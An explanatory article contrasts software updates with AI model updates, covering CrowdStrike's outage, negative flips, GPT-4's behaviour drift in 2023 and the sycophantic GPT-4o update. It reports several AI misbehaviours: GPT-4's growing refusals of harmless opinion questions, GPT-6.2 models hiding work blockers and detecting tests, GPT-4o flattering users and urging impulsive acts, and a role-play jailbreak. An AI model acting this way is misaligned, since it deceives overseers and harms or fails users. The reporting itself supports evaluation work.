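# How updating general-purpose AI models differs from updating traditional software

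## How conventional software and AI models are updated

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and used for many different products and tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Providers keep changing these models after release, as software companies do with their programs. An update is any change the provider makes to what users of a released model get. For example, the provider may retrain the model, give it a new tool or move it to other hardware.

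Such changes are common, and most attract little attention. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents research by The Future Society, a nonprofit, on 143 changelogs from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, roughly the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and that 4.8% focused on safety and security. The larger figure counts new features and wider availability whether or not anything went wrong, so it measures how many updates might deserve scrutiny. The researchers also argue that updates affect AI models in more complex ways than they affect traditional software, yet they cite CrowdStrike's July 2024 update, a notorious failure of ordinary software, as a warning. Whether the contrast holds depends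 on how ordinary updates work and fail.

### A conventional release

Suppose a web shop charges for delivery on orders under 50 euros and wants to lower the limit to 40. A programmer changes one line in one file, and version-control software records the old line, the new line, the author and the date. A specification, which may be a long document or a single sentence from the manager, states that orders of 40 euros or more should ship free. The programmer uses it to write tests, each with an input and a known right answer. For example, the program should charge for delivery on an order of 39.99 euros but not on one of 40.00. All the older tests are run again as well, because the change may have broken something that worked before, which engineers call a regression.

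Other programs may depend on the one being updated, and their owners need to know whether the new version is safe to adopt. Many projects show this through the version number. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer) sets out a scheme in which each version has three numbers, such as 3.1.0. Developers raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for an addition that leaves existing uses intact, and the first for a change that breaks existing uses. A program that needs version 3.1.0 of a component can therefore use later versions below 4.0.0. For the scheme to work, developers must declare a public API (application programming interface), the functions and formats that other programs may rely on, and must never alter a version after releasing it. If they break something by accident, they release another version that restores the old behaviour.

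Release then proceeds in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a typical sequence for the security company's own code. Automated tests check pieces of code separately and together, as well as their speed and their behaviour under stress. The new version then runs on the company's own computers, goes to early adopters, and becomes available to all customers, who may stay one or two versions behind. If a fault appears during this process, the company can restore the previous version, which engineers call a rollback.

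### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The CrowdStrike file that brought down millions of computers did not go through that sequence. CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a sensor that watches for attacks on each customer's machine. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can halt the whole computer. CrowdStrike releases new sensor code through the staged process. It also sends out small configuration files, which contain new detection patterns but no code. It needs to deliver these files quickly because attackers change their methods, and in 2024 it released them after an automatic check, without a staged rollout.

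According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the cause was a mismatch between a new feature's definition and the code that supplied its inputs. Version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024, added the feature to detect attacks through named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied 20.

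The missing input caused no problems for almost five months. Every detection pattern in that period had a wildcard, a rule that accepts any value, in field 21, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. An engineer had picked the data for the 12 automated test cases by hand and also used a wildcard in field 21 throughout, so the tests didn't reveal the problem. A stress test in March passed, and four patterns released in March and April worked as intended.

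On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which contained a real condition for field 21. The validator, a program that checks each file before release, had compared that pattern with the definition's 21 fields and approved it. The sensor on customers' machines then tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total. Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed, so Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. CrowdStrike could report only on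 29 July that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again, which is within the usual week-to-week variation.

The engineers could later trace the crash to a single entry in a list. When Windows crashes, it can save a crash dump, a copy of what was in memory at that moment. The dump showed which instruction in CrowdStrike's driver had failed. A processor register held the position of the requested item, number 20, which is the 21st item because counting starts at zero. The dump also contained the list, which had twenty valid addresses followed by a 21st value that was not a valid address.

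The repairs were equally specific. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the two counts whenever the sensor is built. The check was in use by 27 July and showed that no other feature, on any platform, had the same mismatch. On 25 July the engineers added a guard against reading past the end of the list. New tests put a specific value into every field, and the company now releases detection patterns in stages. CrowdStrike could say that this particular failure is "now incapable of recurring".

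A change that nobody regarded as code can cause a conventional software update to fail on a vast scale, even after the update has passed its tests. Anyone who claims that AI updates are uniquely risky must account for such failures.

### What a deployed model consists of

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers first set the weights in a large training run on broad data, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for the models in ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then has the model write its own answers and gives them scores, called reward signals, that make similar answers more or less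 likely. Different signals reflect correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts affects how the trained model answers.

An ordinary update to such a model repeats the post-training with adjustments. OpenAI's teams test many small adjustments one by one and then combine them into a single new model. They run evaluations on it, which are sets of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. Staff who know the intended behaviour also talk to the model, and a small share of users try it before everyone receives it. If the result disappoints, the company can go back to the previous version. This process is broadly the same as the web shop's.

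Users rarely interact with the weights alone. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the provider or a product's developer, comes before the user's message. The model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A tool is an outside function that the model can call, such as web search, a browser or a code runner. Serving means running the trained model on hardware to answer requests. A provider can update any of these separately.

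| Layer | What an update alters | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All the weights, through a new first training run; in effect a new model | Possibly only the product's name and the format of requests |
| Post-training | The weights again, usually to change manner, skills or refusals | The data behind the base model; the format of requests |
| Modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, image or audio) | What the model can take in or produce, and usually the weights too | The product around it, in part |
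| System prompt | The standing instructions that precede every conversation | The weights |
| Harness | Which files, memories and earlier messages reach the model, and what happens to its output | The weights |
| Tools | What the model can read and do outside the conversation | The weights, unless the provider also trains the model to use the tool |
| Serving | Hardware, rounding of numbers, grouping of requests, settings for choosing words | The weights and the instructions, at least by intention |
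| Model name | Which version answers a request | Every version itself |

Giving a model tools (the tools row) creates a risk that text-only chat mostly lacks. A model with a browser reads pages written by strangers, and these may contain a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the model wrongly follows as an instruction.

A developer who builds a product on a model requests it by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a new version at any time. Others refer to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider commits to keeping unchanged. A developer who uses an alias may encounter a silent change, which is a change in behaviour that the provider did not announce, whether or not it was intended.

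Several of these layers are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. If a harness drops half of a conversation, an engineer can find the faulty code much as CrowdStrike's engineers found theirs. However, such a bug seldom causes a crash and instead makes the model's answers worse. This happened in 2025, when the quality of Anthropic's Claude's answers declined although its weights had not changed.

### Sampling, temperature and determinism

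An AI model can return different outputs for the same input because of a setting. People often mistake this variation for a property of the model and contrast it with conventional programs, which they say return the same output every time.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities,

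*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

and picks one token at random according to them. This random choice is sampling, and *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a chance of 73%. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and as the temperature approaches 0 it wins every time. Developers choose higher temperatures when they want variety. Even then the randomness is usually artificial: a random-number generator that starts from the same seed makes the same choices again.

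At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer to the same question every time, but in practice it often does not. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why. It reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open model, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

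The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many people's requests together, and the size of the group, which varies with traffic, affects the order of the additions. Once the order no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were the same.

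Fixed arithmetic slows models down. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request that needs it can cut the throughput of its whole group by 56%, and suggested that this was why the technique had stayed largely in debugging. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since reduced the slowdown in *Detent*, where each token took between 1.04 and 1.17 times as long as in standard serving, compared with between 1.67 and 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

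Deterministic serving is also harder to get right than the Feynman test suggests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define it strictly as producing scores that agree to the last bit whenever the model, configuration, prompt and state of the random-number generator are the same. They tested the deterministic modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Most setups matched throughout with one small Llama model, but every setup produced mismatches with a small Gemma model. Their own system, which comes with machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

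A model with fixed weights, fixed arithmetic and fixed sampling is therefore as deterministic as the web shop. That helps an engineer reproduce a strange answer, but it helps little with updates, because the old and new versions can each repeat their own answers perfectly and still differ from each other in any way. Qin and colleagues make the related point that a system can satisfy their definition and still compute the wrong thing every time.

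### Behaviour without a specification

CrowdStrike's miscount was plainly an error because two written statements disagreed, one with 21 fields and one with 20. Most of what a general-purpose model does has no such written statement to be checked against. No document specifies how long an answer about a headache should be, or how firmly the model should contradict a user who is half right. This is because developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without data, as *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) points out.

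Some of a model's behaviour can be checked against a standard. A sum has a right answer, and code the model writes either passes its tests or fails them. Providers also write down general aims, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, though OpenAI has acknowledged that its tests before release did not cover everything in that document. But a rule such as "be helpful without flattering" does not determine right answers the way a delivery limit of 40 euros does, so somebody has to judge each reply.

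Version numbers are much less informative for AI models than for conventional software. A provider can declare the format of requests and replies and keep to it, but an update that follows the format may still break a product that relied on one-line answers. No declared rule determines whether such a change is compatible.

Updates to conventional software and AI models also differ in how much else they affect. In the web shop, the delivery rule and the password check can sit in separate files, so editing one leaves the other unchanged. A model uses one set of weights for every task, so post-training meant to make conversation friendlier also adjusts numbers used in arithmetic, translation and programming. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues, then engineers at Google, described this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing about prediction systems built for a specific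 job, where a new input could change the importance of all the others, and they applied the same principle to training settings and the choice of data. In general-purpose models, the problem extends from the inputs of one task to all the tasks the model performs.

Anyone who has two versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other to get an exact list of differences, as with two versions of a program. But nobody can tell from that list how the model's behaviour changed. The practical alternative is to give both versions the same questions and compare their answers. Average scores are misleading here, because a new version may score higher overall and still fail on items that the old one got right. Researchers call each such item a negative flip.

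Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of older and newer open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They looked for negative flips, which are problems that the older version got right and the newer one got wrong. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. One word problem described a teacher who has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay 15 dollars. The older version gave the correct answer of 7,425 dollars. The newer one answered 2,925, the result of counting the weekday classes once instead of five times. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and in each pair the newer version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that the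 older one had solved.

The two researchers then tested whether such losses could be predicted. They tried the model's confidence in its answer, the distance between the two versions' probabilities, and several other signals. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the versions diverged more often improved the prediction. No signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the loss rates may not apply to the largest systems. Computing the signals also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

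The same update can harm one customer more than another, even when both use the model for the same task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Developers commonly upgrade such a system by changing the model's name in their code, assuming the newer model is better in every respect. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, regressions came to 4.8% under one set of instructions and 11.5% under another. A provider that tested the upgrade with only the first set would have underestimated regressions for users of the second by more than half.

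### Where ordinary software behaves the same way

Conventional programs are less predictable than the web shop example suggests. Many do several things at once, and the result can depend on which part finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab explains that when many processor cores add to one running total, the order of additions depends on their timing, so the same program with the same input may return slightly different sums. Timing bugs like this can vanish when an engineer tries to reproduce them. Forgotten code can also cause large losses. Sculley and colleagues report that the trading firm Knight Capital lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

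Specifications offer less protection than they seem to, too. Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, whatever the documentation promises. (Wright did not choose the name, as he was quick to point out in an interview, SE Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024).)

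An update on 30 January 2023 at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is an example of the law. GitHub upgraded the program that packs source code for download, and the new version compressed the files slightly differently. The unpacked contents were identical, but the packed files had different checksums, the short codes computed from a file to detect tampering. Many systems had recorded the old checksums and now rejected the downloads, so GitHub rolled the change back. *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (GitHub, 2023) explains that the company had never meant to guarantee the exact bytes of the packed files, though it had not always been clear about this.

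Engineers at Google had a similar problem with a fast hash function, a routine that turns data into short codes for quick lookup. A comment in the code warned that the method could change, but according to Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, tests and live systems came to depend on it anyway, which delayed improvements. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (maskray, 2026) describes the same kind of problem in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A hidden reliance on the order of equal items after sorting, for example, can make a compiler's output vary from one build to the next.

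Silent changes and users who rely on unpromised behaviour are thus old problems, but they are much greater in degree for AI models. Nearly everything that users value in a model is behaviour outside any declared interface, such as its tone, the length of its answers and its willingness to help with a borderline request. Sculley and colleagues had already warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without declaring it, and noted that even an improvement can harm a system that has adapted to the old errors.

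The remedies carry over less well to AI models. eaftan's *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recommends shuffling the order in which a program lists stored items on every run, so that nobody can come to depend on it. A provider could hardly randomize a model's manner in the same way. GitHub instead promised to keep its downloads byte-for-byte stable for at least a year, and to give six months' notice of any intended change after that. Anyone can verify that promise by comparing two checksums. A model snapshot is a similar promise about one version, but customers who cannot see the weights can check it only through the model's answers. When they move to the next version, they have no equivalent of a checksum for its behaviour, so they have to run their own evaluations again.

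## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered developers both versions of each model but disclosed little about what it had changed between them. The results are evidence of a change in what GPT-4 did when asked, but they don't establish a decline in what it could do, although many readers took them as proof that it was getting worse.

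### Two snapshots, the same questions

The researchers, at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, chose eight tasks whose answers are fairly easy to score. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the choice of each token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 99.995% of the time at that temperature. For each task, the researchers recorded a main score, such as accuracy, and the length of the response in characters. They also recorded the answer mismatch, which is the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers, ignoring differences in wording or intermediate steps.

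One task was to say whether a number is prime. The test had 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) before answering yes or no in square brackets. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a number was prime 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June. Its responses suggest that accuracy fell because the June version usually didn't write out the steps. Asked about 17077, the March version checked whether it was even, found its square root, listed the primes below that root, reported that none divided it, and correctly concluded that it was prime. The June version just answered "No". Across the whole test, the average length of GPT-4's responses fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9,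 about the length of "[No]". Asking for steps had raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March, from 59.6%, but raised it by only 0.1 points in June, from 51.0%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and giving the same answer every time scores 50% on a balanced test.

GPT-3.5 had a different problem in March. It tended to write "No" before working through the steps, so its official answer could be wrong even when its reasoning reached the right conclusion. The June version worked through the steps before answering.

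| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak: answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
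| Programming: code passes as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Programming: code passes once added text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. This one asked the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. Lower figures in those two rows are better from OpenAI's point of view, since a model is not supposed to answer these questions. GPT-4 therefore became safer by this measure over the same three months.

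GPT-4 also became more reluctant to answer harmless questions. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, it gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. On visual puzzles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both improved by about two percentage points. The changes were mixed overall, and the two models often moved in opposite directions on the same task.

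### Behaviour and capability

When the first version of the paper appeared, many users had been convinced for a couple of months that GPT-4 was declining. Some suspected OpenAI of cutting quality to save computing costs, which the company denied. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper contained no evidence for this suspicion, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

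Their argument depends on the difference between capability and behaviour. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, and its behaviour is how it responds to a particular prompt. They explain that models acquire capabilities in the long first training run, which costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, is cheaper and more frequent, and it shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress capabilities. One would therefore expect behaviour to change a good deal between March and June and capabilities to stay much the same.

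Narayanan and Kapoor then objected to two of the tests. In the first version of the paper, the researchers had tested primality only on primes, so the right answer was always yes. GPT-4's accuracy on those 500 numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. When Narayanan and Kapoor ran the models on 500 composite numbers, the result was reversed, because the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, all four models were equally bad at the task and only their default guess had changed. They also objected to the programming test, because the June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the researchers had counted such code as failing without checking whether the program inside was right.

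The revised paper largely confirms the critics' view of the programming results. Once Chen and colleagues removed the text that GPT-4 had begun adding around its code, the model's success rate on 50 easy problems rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The dispute over prime numbers is harder to settle. The revised test includes 500 composite numbers, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 50%, as does one that always answers "composite". A change of default guess therefore can no longer cause a huge drop by itself. GPT-4 scored 84% in March, far above 50%. If it identified as many primes correctly as in the first version of the test, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composite numbers, which conflicts with the critics' own run, where it recognised almost none.

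The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the balanced test without any division. The critics had ruled out such shortcuts by using only products of two primes above 30. The published examples fit this explanation. In March, GPT-4 correctly classified 16450 as composite because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but it misclassified 4323 after incorrectly writing that dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder.

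None of this proves that GPT-4 relied on last digits. The researchers read its working for eight numbers and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. The critics looked at similar working and thought the model was only pretending to check, because it listed the possible divisors of 19997 and said that none of them worked, but did not do any of the divisions. But a score of 84% on this test is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes, so it is also weak evidence that the June version had lost the ability.

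The happy-number task, which the researchers added in the revision, is better evidence. To find out whether a number is happy, one squares its digits, adds the squares and repeats the process with the sum. The number is happy if this eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because it gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, and it could not identify them by their last digit. In March, GPT-4 got 27.0% right when it answered at once and 83.6% when the prompt asked for steps, so writing out the steps greatly improved its accuracy on this task. In June, asking for steps raised its accuracy only from 32.0% to 35.2%, because it no longer wrote them. The test cannot show whether the June version would have counted correctly if a different prompt had got it to write the steps.

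The critics were right that the study measured behaviour rather than ability, but they were equally clear that changes in behaviour still matter to anyone running a product. People find working prompts by trial and error, and a change in behaviour can make those prompts useless even if another prompt would still bring out the ability. A program that passed GPT-4's code straight to a Python interpreter would have failed on 90% of the problems in June, although the code had improved. GitHub's download change similarly altered the packaging and left the contents intact.

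In a separate test of how well GPT-4 followed instructions, the researchers asked it to answer a question about a scientific abstract with "yes" or "no" in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it kept the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the word. A person would hardly notice the change, but a program that searches for the exact text "[yes]" would miss the answer.

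The same update also improved an agent in LangChain, a popular framework for building software on language models. The agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia and could read the model's output only in a fixed format. In March, GPT-4 could find the right answer but ignore the format, which made the agent report an error. GPT-4's score on the agent's questions rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell by almost nine points.

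Developers could keep using the March snapshot in existing products, so the June update did not have to be undone to protect them. But OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained, so developers still had to adapt eventually. Chen and colleagues advised companies to keep testing the models they depend on, and outside monitors have since begun regularly testing many more models.

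### Gains and losses behind one average

GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Average accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

Suppose a provider tests two versions on 1,000 items, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The new version gets 50 more items right overall, and very different updates can produce that figure:

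| Items | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 800 | 650 |
| Wrong before, right after | 50 | 200 |
| Right before, wrong after | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong before and after | 150 | 0 |
| Right after the update | 850 | 850 |

The third row counts the negative flips. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as their share of the items that the old version got right:

negative flip rate = (right before, wrong after) / (right before).

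Update A has a rate of 0%, and Update B has a rate of 150/800, or 18.75%. Dividing by all 1,000 items would give Update B a rate of 15%, so rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same denominator. Update B has the highest rate possible with a five-point gain, because the old version had only 200 errors to correct. A customer whose work consists mostly of the 150 lost items would find Update B far worse than the old version, but the provider's chart would show the same five-point gain for both updates.

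On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June 2023, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points. These published figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions were negative flips, which GPT-4 answered correctly in March and incorrectly in June. The lower limit applies if no answers went from wrong to right, and the upper limit applies if none changed from one wrong answer to another.

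Some answers change by chance. When Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so the update accounts for most of that change, but sampling alone could produce a difference of a few percent. Sheng and Lu set the temperature to 0 to avoid this problem. They also describe an alternative by Jon-Paul Cacioli, who samples each version repeatedly before counting an item as changed.

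The lost answers may also have been lucky guesses, as some of GPT-4's correct answers about primes may have been. Sheng and Lu tested this by pairing items that the old version had answered correctly, one later lost and one kept, and comparing how confident the old version had been about each. On a multiple-choice benchmark, it had been less confident about the lost item in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update, so many of the lost answers there had been uncertain even before the update. On a set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Few programming answers were lost, so these percentages are rough, but the old version's confidence was a poor guide to which programs would still be correct after the update.

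### Training a new version to keep old answers

A provider can try to prevent negative flips during training. An early method comes from image recognition: *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2021, adds a penalty for departing from the old model. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes one form of the penalty, which in simplified notation is

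*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σᵢ (α + β*c*ᵢ) ‖*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ‖².

The new model is trained to make *L* small. *L*₀ is the usual measure of how wrong the new model is on the training examples. For training example *i*, *s*ᵢ stands for the scores that the old model gives to the possible answers and *s*′ᵢ for those of the new model, so the last factor grows as the two sets of scores move apart. The value of *c*ᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. If α is 1 and β is 5, the same difference in scores is penalized six times as heavily where the old model was right as where it was wrong. The new model therefore tends to imitate the old one where it was correct and has more freedom elsewhere. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

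The penalty in positive-congruent training reduces the loss of correct answers on ordinary inputs, but its designers did not aim to preserve robustness, the ability to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* addresses regressions in robustness.

*MUSCLE* (2024) applied the idea to language models. It addresses a common situation in which a developer has fine-tuned a base model for one task, such as summarising conversations, and the provider then releases a better base model. Fine-tuning the new base model in the usual way raises accuracy but also causes some negative flips. The method instead trains a compatibility adapter, an addition to the new base model that learns the task while drawing on the old fine-tuned model for the items and tokens that model already got right. This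 is meant to keep most of the new model's accuracy while losing fewer of the old model's correct answers.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), also on image classification, describes a method meant to preserve the margin, which is how far the correct answer is ahead of its rivals. If an update shrinks the margin, a slight further shift can turn even a confident correct answer into an error.

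*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a change similar to GPT-4's new tendency to decline opinion survey questions. Developers want a model to decline questions it cannot answer, but a model that learns to do so may also decline questions it used to get right. The proposed system, ReFrain, leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto that can only replace an answer with an abstention. Its designers set the veto's threshold by measuring, on held-out images, how many correct answers it would remove.

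Negative flips can also come from a component outside the model. Many products use a retriever, a search program that finds documents for the model to read, and their owners may replace it with one that scores better on average. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the losses query by query when an independently trained retriever replaces the old one, without retraining anything.

A customer who cannot retrain the model can keep the old version running and send it the requests that look risky. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the traffic. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1 on programming problems, the old version repaired 29.4% of the negative flips, and overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. In two other updates they examined closely, the repairs brought no clear net gain because the old version failed some items that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signal after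 seeing the results, which a company routing live requests could not do.

Nearly all of these methods need items with known right answers, and much of what changed in GPT-4 had no right answer. For example, whether a refusal to give a political opinion is a loss or an improvement depends on what the provider wants. Somebody has to decide which old behaviours to keep before any penalty can protect them.

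### Mixed results in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's November 2026 releases contain the same mixture, in far more capable models. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

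OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also compares the models on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. On most of these tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the release, covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

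This kind of omission is harder to catch than GPT-4's stray formatting, which at least made programs fail visibly. Suppose an accountant asks a model for a yearly total, but the file for March is missing. A response that notes the missing file would still be useful, but if the model just adds up the other eleven months, the accountant gets a plausible wrong number. A higher score for completed tasks would not show which of these the model does.

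OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. These don't change the models' weights, so they help only in products that include them. Citing the system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company also found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. OpenAI had tested the new models against the old one and published where they did worse on the day of release, whereas in 2023 outsiders had to question two snapshots of GPT-4 to discover what had changed.

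Such comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor did, and Mowshowitz therefore expects evaluations to become more misleading. He also argues that the challenge grows with each model, so an unchanged alignment score means that safety is not keeping up. The lower number of improper actions may be a real improvement, or it may partly result from the model more often detecting that it is in a simulation.

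## GPT-4o's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in some detail how it had trained and tested it. Its explanation shows which checks the update had passed, and why.

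### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It expected users to notice little and did not explain the changes in detail. Some users soon posted startling answers from ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) describes one user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. It also praised the clarity of another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version had also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

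OpenAI staff monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly because it required no new weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. CrowdStrike had withdrawn its faulty file after 78 minutes, but that fault was obvious because it crashed computers. A flattering chatbot still answers every question, so OpenAI had to judge from users' reactions whether anything was wrong.

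Rolling back the update was simpler than recovery had been for CrowdStrike's customers, since nobody had to repair a machine by hand. But the restored version, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The same weights produced those gains and the flattery, so a rollback could not remove one and keep the other.

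The two reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe a chatbot that flattered some people throughout the spring and summer. They do not tie these cases to the April version, which was in use for only a few days.

### How the reward signals combined

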